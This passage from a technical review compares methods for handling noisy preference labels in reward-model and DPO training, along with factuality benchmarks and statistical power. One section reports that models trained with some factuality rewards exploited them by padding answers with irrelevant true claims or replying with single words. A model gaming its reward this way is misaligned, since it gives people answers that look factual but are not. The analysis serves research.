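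| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 43.6% / 41.6% | 40.3% / 38.2% | 48.3% / 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 44.5% / 37.1% | 48.1% / 38.7% | 46.9% / 39.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, CPO | 35.9% / 40.3% | 35.3% / 34.8% | 40.1% / 43.8% |

RE-PO beat the plain loss in every row on both measures, by an average of 3.4 points on the length-adjusted measure. Smoothing made almost no difference on average, but it beat RE-PO on the length-adjusted measure for Llama with SimPO and on both measures for Mistral with CPO.

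The DPO rows best isolate the effect of the weights, because RE-PO also changes the other base losses. It turns each base loss into a probability before applying the weights, and this recovers the original loss at w = 1 only for DPO. For IPO it gives −log σ(2h/β), where h is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios. That loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin. The large gain for Llama with IPO could therefore come from replacing IPO's loss rather than from giving bad labels less weight.

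The paper also tested rDPO, whose length-adjusted scores were 28.1% on Mistral and 37.3% on Llama. The Llama score is 3.5 points below plain DPO's, although rDPO had usually beaten DPO when researchers added random label flips. A likely reason is that these labels contain few random flips for rDPO to correct. The Llama dataset's name indicates that a reward model called ArmoRM ranked the responses, and a reward model that misjudges a pair will misjudge it the same way every time.

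RE-PO's lead over smoothing also depends heavily on its settings. The researchers tried eight combinations of starting reliability and update speed on Mistral with DPO. The combination reported in the table scored 35.5%, while the other seven scored between 30.1% and 33.4% and averaged 31.3%. At that average, RE-PO's lead over plain DPO would shrink from 7.0 points to 2.8, and its lead over smoothing from 5.8 to 1.6.

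### One annotator or 227

The UltraFeedback data don't include annotator identities, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. Differences between weights came only from the model's own margins. The table therefore reports a test of weights for pairs and can't show whether weighting annotators helps.

RE-PO did give low weights to some odd labels. In one pair, the prompt asked for only a category number. The recorded winner gave the right number, then invented further questions and answered them, some wrongly. The loser gave the same number and one line of explanation. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.04.

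A second experiment used MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. Compared with plain DPO, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains were almost as large when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge. But the experiment compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, and the RGPO experiment that used DPO on the same dataset also had no other baseline.

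RE-PO was not tested with one reliability shared by all 227 annotators. Only comparing that version with the one that learns a reliability for each annotator would show what the identities add. Suppose two annotators give equal numbers of labels and have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.65. At a margin of zero, their labels push with forces of 0.45 and 0.15. If they share a reliability of 0.80, both push with a force of 0.30. The DPO gains were no larger overall with identities (3.0 and 4.4 points) than without them on UltraFeedback (7.0 and 3.3 points), but the datasets differ too much to settle whether identities help.

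### Reward models trained on the same flipped labels

Those results all concern language models trained directly on preferences. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models with the plain, smoothed, rDPO and ROPO losses, each starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared these with their own method, collaborative reward modeling (CRM), which filters pairs during training.

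CRM trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose recorded labels it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains on them. The share of pairs kept is one minus the estimated flip rate. Each epoch starts with clear pairs and moves on to close ones.

The table gives preference accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset for the first two datasets, and on RewardBench for the models trained on Skywork's curated pairs.

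| Training data | Labels flipped | Plain | Smoothed | rDPO | ROPO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.2% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| | 20% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| | 40% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 56.4% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| | 20% | 67.3% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| | 40% | 62.6% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.1% |
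| Skywork | 0% | 83.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 81.9% | 86.2% |
| | 20% | 69.4% | 74.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 78.8% |
| | 40% | 60.6% | 61.7% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 69.4% |

The Skywork results fit the theory well. With no added label flips, smoothing and rDPO each lowered accuracy by about two and a half points. With 20% of the labels flipped, they raised it by four or five points. At 40%, rDPO did worse than the plain loss, probably because it needs far more data at that rate. On HH-RLHF, neither correction changed accuracy by much more than a point until the flip rate reached 40%.

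Smoothing also did about as well as rDPO here, although it was usually the worst method in the DPO experiments, so poor DPO results aren't a good reason to reject it for training a separate reward model. The ranking changed again when Zhang and colleagues used the HH-RLHF reward models, trained without added flips, in reinforcement learning. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the rDPO-based model's answers to reference answers 41% of the time and the reference answers 16%. For smoothing, the figures were 30% and 25%, although the two reward models differed by less than a percentage point in accuracy.

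CRM had the highest accuracy in seven of the nine rows. Its lead isn't due to filtering alone, because CRM also adds a second model and a different training order, while the four losses differ only in their formulas. In an ablation, CRM did worse when each model filtered its own pairs. But both models learn from the same labels, so they are unlikely to catch errors that most annotators share, as with the ten voting models in the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments.

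The paper also reports RewardBench scores for the models trained on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The plain-loss rows for HH-RLHF with no flips and UltraFeedback with 40% flipped are identical in all five figures. One of them is probably a copying error, so the gains over those two baselines are unreliable.

### SelectiveRM and a wider set of baselines

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (ICML 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing a new method called SelectiveRM against 15 methods from research on noisy labels. The paper first estimates the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

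| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (based on Reddit votes) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flagged label may be correct. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, so the 321,600 samples are apparently single responses marked as chosen or rejected. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labeled bad, and a model given only that response could not predict the label. The SHP figure of 47.8% is also implausible as an error rate. If that share of the labels were randomly flipped, the whole dataset would be only as useful as about 700 clean labels, by Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate.

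A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, because shared errors are easy to predict and a tool like Cleanlab will rarely flag them. On UltraFeedback, the share of labels that conflicted with the reward model's predictions in *PLC-DPO* was nearly four times the share that Cleanlab flagged.

SelectiveRM uses the same idea of consistency to filter data during training. It matches labelled examples with the model's predictions, including predictions for other responses. The cost of a match is

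‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

The first term is the squared distance between the two responses' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their text. The second is the loss between one response's label and the score predicted for the other. The method matches a fixed share of the data in the way that makes the total of these terms smallest, and ignores the rest. A label that contradicts the scores of similar responses would add a lot to the total, so it tends to be left out. The share kept is one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate.

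The researchers used the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels and flipped 20% of the training labels. They trained the same small network with every method, using fixed embeddings from an existing reward model, and chose the learning rate and batch size by grid search. This setup isolates the effect of the training objective better than the other designs do. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that a model's scores explain, for SelectiveRM and some of the baselines.

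| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-Teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| NLS | 0.195 | 0.441 | 0.703 |
| CSGN | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM did best on all three datasets, though its lead on UltraFeedback was tiny. On HelpSteer, ILDE, which adjusts the target for each sample, had a lower mean absolute error (0.077 against 0.087). NLS is label smoothing with a negative rate and has the same form as the rDPO loss. NLS clearly beat Co-Teaching, in which two networks choose training samples for each other, much as in CRM, so filtering does not always beat loss correction.

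In an ablation on PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping samples raised R² more than comparing neighbours by embedding distance did. A version that did neither reached an R² of 0.684. Adding only the embedding distance raised it to 0.710, and adding only sample dropping raised it to 0.751.

The experiment scored single responses, so neither R² nor the error measures reported earlier show how well a model ranks pairs. According to the paper, the method also assumes that clean labels are more consistent with their neighbours than noisy labels are, and systematic noise could break this assumption.

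### DORM and a trusted validation set

RE-PO, CRM and SelectiveRM all assess labels using what the model has learned from other labels. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate, trusted validation set, and raises a weight when doing so reduces the reward model's loss on that set.

The method starts by guessing each sample's weight as exp(v − γd), where v is how much the model's predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, d is how far the average prediction is from the label, and γ sets how strongly d lowers the weight. This gives more weight to samples the model is uncertain about and less to samples whose labels it confidently contradicts. Training then adjusts the weights and the reward model together, and penalizes weights that move far from the initial guess.

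Zhang and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 samples from five datasets. They used another 10,000 samples for validation and added these to the baselines' training data to make the comparison fair.

| Method | RewardBench score | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.6 | 2.4 |
| Initial guess only | 86.7 | 2.4 |
| Validation-based weights without the guess | 89.4 | 3.5 |
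| Full DORM | 91.5 | 3.5 |

Most of the gain came from the validation set. Increasing its size from 3,500 to 10,000 samples also raised DORM's score from 90.2 to 91.5. Doubling the training data to 100,000 samples had the same effect.

DORM learned one weight for each dataset, not for each pair or annotator, to save computation. By the end of training, HelpSteer2 had a weight of 0.32 and OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce common biases, had 0.06. The experiment shows that a trusted validation set can be used to find a better mixture of datasets, but it gives little evidence about finding individual wrong labels.

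In a test with a smaller model, DORM beat equal weighting by 2.7 points before any labels were flipped and by 3.6 points after 10,000 of the 50,000 labels were flipped. If the flips were spread evenly across the datasets, no set of five dataset weights could separate the flipped labels from the correct ones. DORM was not compared with smoothing or rDPO, so it isn't clear whether a corrected loss would have done as well on the same data.

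Even so, this design is better suited than the others to errors that annotators share, if the validation labels come from experts or checkable sources. A developer could learn a weight for each annotator in the same way, and the validation set would then serve as a large set of gold questions.

### A checklist for reading comparisons

Five questions help in deciding how much a reported gain means for factual accuracy.

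- Is the noise real or added? Added flips let researchers measure recovery, but random ones can't imitate shared error. A study could do so by reversing labels only where the false answer sounds more confident. With real noise, a gain may have nothing to do with wrong labels.
- Did every method get the same tuning? If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of eight equally good settings will look about two points better than average by luck. Researchers should tune smoothing and rDPO as thoroughly as their own method, and choose settings on data that they don't use for the final test.
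- How many training runs are there? The main results in all four papers are single figures. With the same variation between runs, a gap between two single runs has to exceed about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With three runs each, about two and a half points is enough. *RE-PO* reports three runs for training time but not for win rates.
- Who judged the results, and on what? DORM's win rates came from another reward model, which may share the biases of the one under test. In SelectiveRM's reinforcement learning test, the judge counted any refusal as safe. Neither shows whether answers were true.
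- Did the method use annotator identities? Of these experiments, only RE-PO's run on MultiPref did. A simple check is to shuffle the identities and train again. If the gain survives, it didn't come from knowing who gave each label.

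## Testing whether the reward model prefers correct answers

Factual accuracy is easy to calculate from pairs with known answers, but building a set of these pairs is hard. Someone has to establish which answers are true, and the false ones should resemble the mistakes that language models make.

### Factuality in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built the factuality part of RewardBench 2 from 475 questions that people had asked a chatbot. The questions had not been public before, which lowers the risk that a reward model was trained on them. Nine language models generated the answers. Some answers are natural, meaning the model simply tried to answer the question. For others, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors.

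GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers put one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones into each item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded the items where it disagreed with GPT-4o, which were about 30% of the total.

A reward model gets a point if it scores the correct answer highest of the four, so guessing gives 25%. This is stricter than a test on pairs. A reward model that gets 88% on this test would get between 88% and 96% if the correct answer were paired with each incorrect answer separately. It would get 88% if all three incorrect answers outscored the correct one in every item it missed, and 96% if only one did.

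Reward models did worst on items with only natural errors. A likely reason is that a language model told to make mistakes produces odd ones, such as the "bat-smacking bonus" in one inaccurate answer about cricket. Natural errors are usually more plausible, and a reward model built on a similar language model may have learned the same errors. A little under half of the final items use natural errors. A developer whose training data contains inserted errors, as F-DPO's did, should check results on the natural-error items separately.

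The answer key has two weaknesses. If GPT-4o and Claude share a misconception, the key is wrong, and a reward model that prefers the correct answer is marked wrong. The discarded items were also probably harder than average, since two strong models disagreed about them. If a reward model were right on 85% of the remaining items and 50% of the discarded ones, its accuracy on the full set would be about 75%.

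### Tests with checkable answers

The correctness part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses existing tests whose answers a program can check, so it doesn't rely on judgments by language models. Four language models each answered up to 500 questions per test, 32 times per question. The researchers dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, which left 2,555 prompts. For the accuracy score, they drew five pairs of answers from each prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

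All the errors are natural, and the same model wrote both answers in a pair, so the two differ little in style. But only two of the five tests, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and GPQA (advanced science), mainly cover knowledge. The others are on mathematics, programming and following instructions. No reward model in the original study scored above 59% on GPQA, so an average over all five tests can hide accuracy close to guessing on difficult facts.

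Exam questions also differ from what people ask chatbots, and the program checks only the final answer, so an explanation full of false statements counts as correct if it ends with the right letter. Malik and colleagues add that reward models may have been exposed to these public test questions. Neither benchmark isolates questions on which lay people share a misconception, so a remedy could make the reward model favor such misconceptions more with little effect on either score.

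Both benchmarks are still in use, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). The table shows results that Liu, Zeng and colleagues published in 2025 for reward models with scores on both benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 factuality | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, with reversed pairs | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 79.8% | 75.1% |
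| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B v0.2 | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter language model used as a judge, scored 87.2% on factuality, which was close to the top, and Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%. Language models have improved a lot since then, so today's best systems can probably do better. The last two reward models in the table rank in opposite order on the two tests, which is a good reason to run both.

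The factuality score is also somewhat useful for predicting how well a reward model selects answers. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. Of the six parts of RewardBench 2, factuality correlated most strongly with the quality of the selected answers.

### Published results on factual tests

The studies of smoothing, rDPO and consensus weights appear to report no results on factual correctness. The existing results come from methods that use knowledge from outside the lay labels. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan came close to testing this, but they measured the value a model assigned to factuality rather than how often it ranked the true answer first.

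One outside source is a fact checker that runs alongside the reward model. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RewardAgent, which finds the factual claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about them and adds a correctness score to an ordinary reward model's score. A second checker tests whether the answer follows instructions, such as a length limit.

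The table lists the factual results. The margins of error are calculated as if the two scores came from separate samples, so they are somewhat too wide for models tested on the same items. But they also leave out variation between training runs, which could make the real uncertainty larger.

| Change | Source of the labels | Factual test | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding reversed pairs to Skywork-Reward-V2 | Public pairs, filtered with human-verified data | RewardBench 2 factuality | 84.6% to 87.9% | ±4 points |
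| Same | Same | PPE correctness | 83.4% to 87.2% | ±2 points |
| Same | Same | JudgeBench, knowledge questions | 76.6% to 79.9% | ±9 points |
| Training on Tulu pairs instead of Skywork pairs | GPT-4o for the Tulu pairs | RewardBench 2 factuality | 8.5 to 12.9 points higher | ±6 points |
| Adding RewardAgent's fact checker | Reward model not retrained | JudgeBench, knowledge questions | 52.9% to 68.2% | ±11 points |
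| F-DPO instead of plain DPO | GPT-4o-mini's factuality labels | TruthfulQA (tests a language model) | 47.2% to 58.5% | ±6 points |
| Smoothing, rDPO or consensus weights | Lay labels | None found | – | – |

Only the first three rows concern correcting wrong labels for a reward model, and they all compare the same two models. The gain on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, is five of 154 pairs. The gain on PPE is large enough that the choice of test items is unlikely to explain it. A third model trained on the same number of extra pairs without reversals could separate the effect of the corrections from that of the extra data.

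For the Tulu comparison, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The Tulu pairs gave the higher factuality score every time. This may be partly because GPT-4o labelled both the Tulu pairs and the test answers, and because there were more Tulu pairs (270,000 against 80,000). Even so, the comparison shows that the choice of training pairs can change the factuality score by about ten points.

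RewardAgent's gain depends on the checker's knowledge. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, the full system scored 68.2% on the knowledge questions. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 52.9%, about the same as the ordinary reward model alone (51.9%). Giving the GPT-4o mini version a search engine lowered its score to 60.7%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material. The fact checker's contribution is hard to isolate, since it added 15 points with the instruction checker and only 7 without it.

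### Why an overall score doesn't answer the question

Many papers on noisy preferences test their reward models on a general benchmark and report an average, which can be misleading. In Malik and colleagues' results, training on the Skywork pairs gave a higher RewardBench 2 average but lower factuality than training on the Tulu pairs for all five starting models, so choosing by the average would have meant picking the less factual reward model every time.

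The original RewardBench covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, but has no factuality category. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores in all four categories, and its robust loss raised the average for a small Qwen model from 61.1% to 62.6%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests random label noise. Replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered the RewardBench average from 84.3% to 75.7%. Both results measure robustness in general and don't show whether the reward model prefers factually correct answers.

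Other studies measure agreement with preferences. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr.DPO, preference accuracy under plain DPO fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. Under Dr.DPO, it fell from 66.2% to 58.8%, but was higher than under smoothing or rDPO at both noise levels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) kept only the 30% of pairs that a small model labelled most confidently. This raised gold reward accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness data from 65.7% with human labels to 70.0%. Neither measure tests factual correctness. Flipping labels at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a standard protocol, also doesn't test the effect of errors that annotators share.

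### Factuality training that did not reproduce

Methods that directly target factual accuracy have also had problems. In October, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five of them in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and none of the published results reproduced in full. These methods train language models rather than reward models, and most use rewards designed by researchers instead of labels from lay annotators.

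The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and ran the same tests on each. The tests included TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a set of short questions with definite answers. For the biographies, a program extracted claims and checked them against web search results. The last column gives the number of claims that were relevant to the prompt and supported by the search results.

| Method | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined to answer | TruthfulQA: correct | Supported, relevant claims per biography |
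|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 10.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 9.7 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 10.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 10.0 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 9.0 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.4 |

No method significantly improved on the untrained model, with two small exceptions. FAITH had higher precision on biographies, but only because it wrote roughly one sentence per person. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a 0-to-1 biography score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. But on TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy fell by about 18 points and FAITH's by about 25.

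Amatya and colleagues trace the failures to the rewards, several of which credit length, format or brevity. FactGRPO's main reward term is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 0.90. A separate relevance term was too weak to prevent this, and 36% of the biographies contained such filler.

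KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Answering therefore scores higher on average than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, a reasonable threshold for short questions. On longer requests, most of the reward stopped working and the answers became long and imprecise. FAITH's reward accepted any answer that appeared inside the correct one, and its training examples were also short, so the model learned to reply with single words.

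These rewards were meant to measure truth, and a reward model trained on lay preferences has even more opportunity to learn to favor length instead. A simple precaution is to make the correct answer the longer one in half of the test pairs, so that a reward model that only measures length will score 50%.

The study's measurements are uncertain. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that produced long text. Using a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, although the large drops remained. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims. Among the claims on which they agreed, the program was correct on 97% of those it accepted and 65% of those it rejected.

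The methods may still work despite the study's results. The researchers trained each one once, often for less time than in the original paper, and FactGRPO got only a tenth of the training reported in its paper. The tests were also too small to detect small gains.

### How many test items are enough

Suppose a remedy raises factual accuracy from 70% to 72%, and on 10% of the items one reward model is right and the other is wrong. The new model must then be the right one on 6% of all items, and the old model on 4%. Only these items provide evidence about which model is better.

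The number of items needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, is approximately

n = 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

where d is the share of items on which the models differ and g is the gain. Here that is 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004)/0.0004, or about 1,950 items. On a test of that size, the new model would win about 117 of the items that separate the two models and lose about 78.

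The factuality part of RewardBench 2, with 475 items, would detect this two-point gain only about 28% of the time. The gain would have to be about four points to be detected 80% of the time. It would have to be about three points on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, so Amatya and colleagues could easily have missed a real two-point improvement from FactAlign.

The 10% figure is an assumption, but it is plausible. In the same study, the final stage of FactGRPO's training changed 38 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong, together 9.8% of the questions. If the models differed on 20% of items, the test would need about 3,900 items. Testing the two models on different items would take about 8,100 items per model. Taking five pairs from each prompt, as PPE does, helps less than using five times as many prompts, because a model that ranks one pair wrongly is likely to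 rank others from the same prompt wrongly.

Variation between training runs also makes a gain harder to detect. If a reward model's true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the chance of detecting the two-point gain with one run of each method on 1,950 items drops from 80% to about 24%. Ten runs of each method and about 3,200 items would bring it back to 80%. Adding items alone would not, because it makes the accuracy estimates for the tested runs more precise without showing how other runs would have turned out.

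Training settings can matter even more. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from one starting model on the same Tulu pairs, varying only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Their factuality scores ranged from 57.3% to 74.3%. (The column is headed "Chat", but its figures match the factuality scores given elsewhere for the same models.) Unequal tuning alone could therefore produce a two-point gain.

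### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A fair test would give every remedy the same pairs, lay labels and starting model. For example, 200 lay annotators could label 10,000 pairs, with five votes per pair (250 per annotator) and an annotator identifier on every vote. The questions should cover subjects that lay people ask about, such as health and personal finance, and each should have an answer that an expert or a reliable source can confirm. The false answers should contain errors that occur naturally.

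Each annotator would also answer 50 gold questions, mixed in with the others and not marked as gold. The training data for every method would include the gold pairs with their correct labels, so that the method using gold questions doesn't get extra information. The table lists each method and its predicted result from the earlier calculations.

| Method | Use of the lay votes | Expected effect under random error | Expected effect under shared error |
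|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | Each vote is a separate label | Baseline | Baseline |
| Smoothing | Same, with a target of 1 − ε | Small gain or none | Little change |
| rDPO | Same, with the corrected loss | Small gain or loss | Little change or worse |
| Disagreement filtering | Keep pairs with at least four matching votes | Gain, unless too few pairs remain | Worse |
| Consensus weights | Weight votes by estimated agreement | Gain if annotators differ | Worse |
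| Gold-question weights | Weight votes by accuracy on each topic | Gain if annotators differ | Gain if the topics are narrow enough |
| Control | Ignore the votes and train on the answer key | Best possible labels | Best possible labels |

The control shows how much correcting the labels could improve accuracy. If the plain loss gives 70% accuracy and training on labels from the answer key gives 80%, a remedy that reaches 72% has recovered a fifth of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. If training on the answer key gives only 71%, wrong labels aren't the main problem. The starting model may lack the knowledge needed to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and handling the votes differently won't fix that.

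Filtering needs a second control that removes the same number of pairs at random from each topic. Otherwise a researcher can't separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of a smaller dataset. Adding a method that reverses suspect labels would also be useful, since Chowdhury and colleagues left open how rDPO compares with such a method.

Every method should get the same number of tuning trials. These should include trials of the learning rate, because rDPO takes larger steps than the plain loss. The researchers should choose the settings on a separate set of gold pairs, since held-out lay votes would contain the annotators' shared errors.

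To test random and shared error separately, the researchers could train on two more sets of labels made from the answer key. They would reverse 20% of the labels at random in one set, and the same number in the other, but only on pairs where the false answer sounds more confident. Both sets would contain the same number of wrong labels, so any difference in how well a remedy works must come from the pattern of the errors. With ten runs of each method on each set, and ten of the control, the experiment would take 190 training runs, not counting the extra controls or the tuning. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their study, so the scale is realistic for a well-funded group.

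The test set needs a similar division. Five lay annotators would vote on each test pair, and the pairs on which at least four chose the false answer would form the shared-error test. If each annotator erred independently on 20% of pairs, fewer than 1% of pairs would qualify. In a pool like the one in the audit example, about 15% would.

Collecting 1,950 such pairs would require screening about 13,000. But the remedies should have larger effects on these pairs than on others. Detecting a change of five points takes about 310 pairs if the models differ on 10% of them and about 620 if they differ on 20%. Screening about 4,000 pairs would yield roughly 620, and the rest would be more than enough for the random-error test.

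The researchers should report the two tests separately, since an average can hide a drop in accuracy on one of them. If filtering raised accuracy by three points on the 85% of pairs where most annotators are right and lowered it by ten on the other 15%, overall accuracy would still rise by about one point.
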